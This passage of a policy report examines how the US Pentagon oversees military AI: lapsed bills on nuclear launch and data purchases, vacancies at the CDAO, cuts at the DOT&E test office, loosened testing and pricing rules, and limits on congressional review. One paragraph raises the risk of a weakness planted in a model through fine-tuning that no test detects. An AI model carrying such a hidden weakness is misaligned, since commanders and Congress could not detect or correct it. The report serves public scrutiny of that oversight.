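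Two earlier bills would have set firmer limits. One, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Pentagon policy already kept a human in control, but the bill's supporters wanted a law because a later administration could rewrite the policy. The bill did not pass, though the 2025 defense act included a milder statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

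The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that agencies would lose information that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. The bill only partly addressed the gap in the law that worried Amodei, because it would have covered the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought phone location data, but probably not a military command such as US Special Operations Command.

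Pending bills on frontier AI, such as the FRONTIER Act, mostly put duties on developers. Under them, a civilian agency would learn more about how a company trains its models, but the bills would do little to control how a commander uses those models.

### Staff, testing and pricing data

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates responsible AI work across the military still has no charter. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organizers were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the military told GAO that they had problems during those months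 that the council could have helped with.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided its Responsible AI plan into 64 tasks. By April 2026 it had finished 35 of them, or about 55 percent, though it had aimed to finish 76 percent by the end of September 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The percentage is a poor measure of safety, because the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) counted finished tasks without measuring whether they made any AI system more trustworthy.

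Some of these delays are older than the current administration. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that the CDAO's AI policy and the plan for carrying out its AI strategy were overdue. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its research and engineering chief, so that it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the change had let the office "move much more quickly". That may be true of delivering AI tools, but the vacancies suggest that the office's oversight work hasn't benefited.

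The independent test office, DOT&E, lost far more people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By September 2025 it was back up to 45 positions. Many of the original 126 were vacant, so the cut in positions somewhat overstates the loss of staff. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reported that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there before the order. On that basis the office lost a little under half of its civilians.

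The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. GAO found several reasons, including canceled programs, finished tests and the office's own decisions that some programs no longer needed oversight. The number of programs per civilian employee still rose from about three to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they now covered fields in which they had no expertise.

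Two of its findings matter particularly for AI. The reorganization closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space. In February 2026, the office was also overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track path for fielding new technology. Staff warned that the services could use such paths to avoid legally required testing.

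Hegseth said the office had "redundant, non-essential" functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In a later speech he acknowledged the tradeoff: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some merit, since a soldier with no defense against drones may be worse off than one with an imperfect defense. GAO found a higher chance of fielding a weapon with a hidden defect, but no actual case of one. But the Pentagon missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing, and in August a group of senators complained in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

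Congress has loosened some checks too. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, published by the Stimson Center think tank, that the 2026 defense bill as proposed would cut both testing requirements and the pricing data that contractors must disclose. Under the final act, a company must normally certify its costs only if the contract is worth more than $10 million, a higher threshold than before. The change makes little difference to the 2025 agreements, which were already largely free of such rules, but it could affect ordinary contracts that follow them. Pricing data might show investigators whether the Pentagon had paid for a large training run.

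### Is internal review enough?

The Pentagon's critics have different complaints. Toh and Ayoub argue that the military adopts AI faster than it learns the dangers, and doubt that it can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to letting AI companies make "risk determinations with life-or-death consequences". Gledhill worries that the government is giving up its means of testing suppliers' claims.

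The administration relies on law and the chain of command for oversight. The law of war applies to a strike whether or not a model suggested the target, and NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties however capable AI becomes. Elected members of Congress can question those commanders in secret. Secret review has advantages over public reporting, because a cleared committee can examine a classified model without revealing it to an enemy.

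The argument is stronger for how models are used than for how they are trained. A commander can be held responsible for ordering a strike, but hardly for a weakness that a company introduced through fine-tuning and no test has found. The Air Force's complaint about opaque models suggests that the commander's own experts may not know about the weakness either. No published rule clearly requires the Pentagon to tell Congress that it has obtained a retrained model, so a committee may have to learn that the model exists before it can ask about it.

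Committees also have a lot to read. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael told an audience that AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200. That would get reports to Congress sooner, but if officials don't check the drafts carefully, Congress may learn about military AI from model-written text that nobody at the Pentagon fully understood.

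A committee with a determined chair can subpoena documents and witnesses rather than rely on reports. Gallego and Warren, who have asked some of the most pointed questions, are in the Senate minority and can't issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so its committees could subpoena the unredacted AI contracts or the evidence about Minab, though an administration can resist a subpoena for months or years.

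Outsiders can read the 2023 directive, NSPM-11 and GAO's reports, and check whether the Pentagon fills its vacancies. They can't see the test results for government versions or the classified annex. They also can't tell which weapons have gone through the senior review because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

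Even the number of AI tools is uncertain. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. Toh and Ayoub cite more than 800 unclassified projects in 2023. Both figures could be right, because a project is not the same as a use. The Pentagon's inventories are secret, so the public can't reconcile the two numbers or find out which tools use a frontier model.
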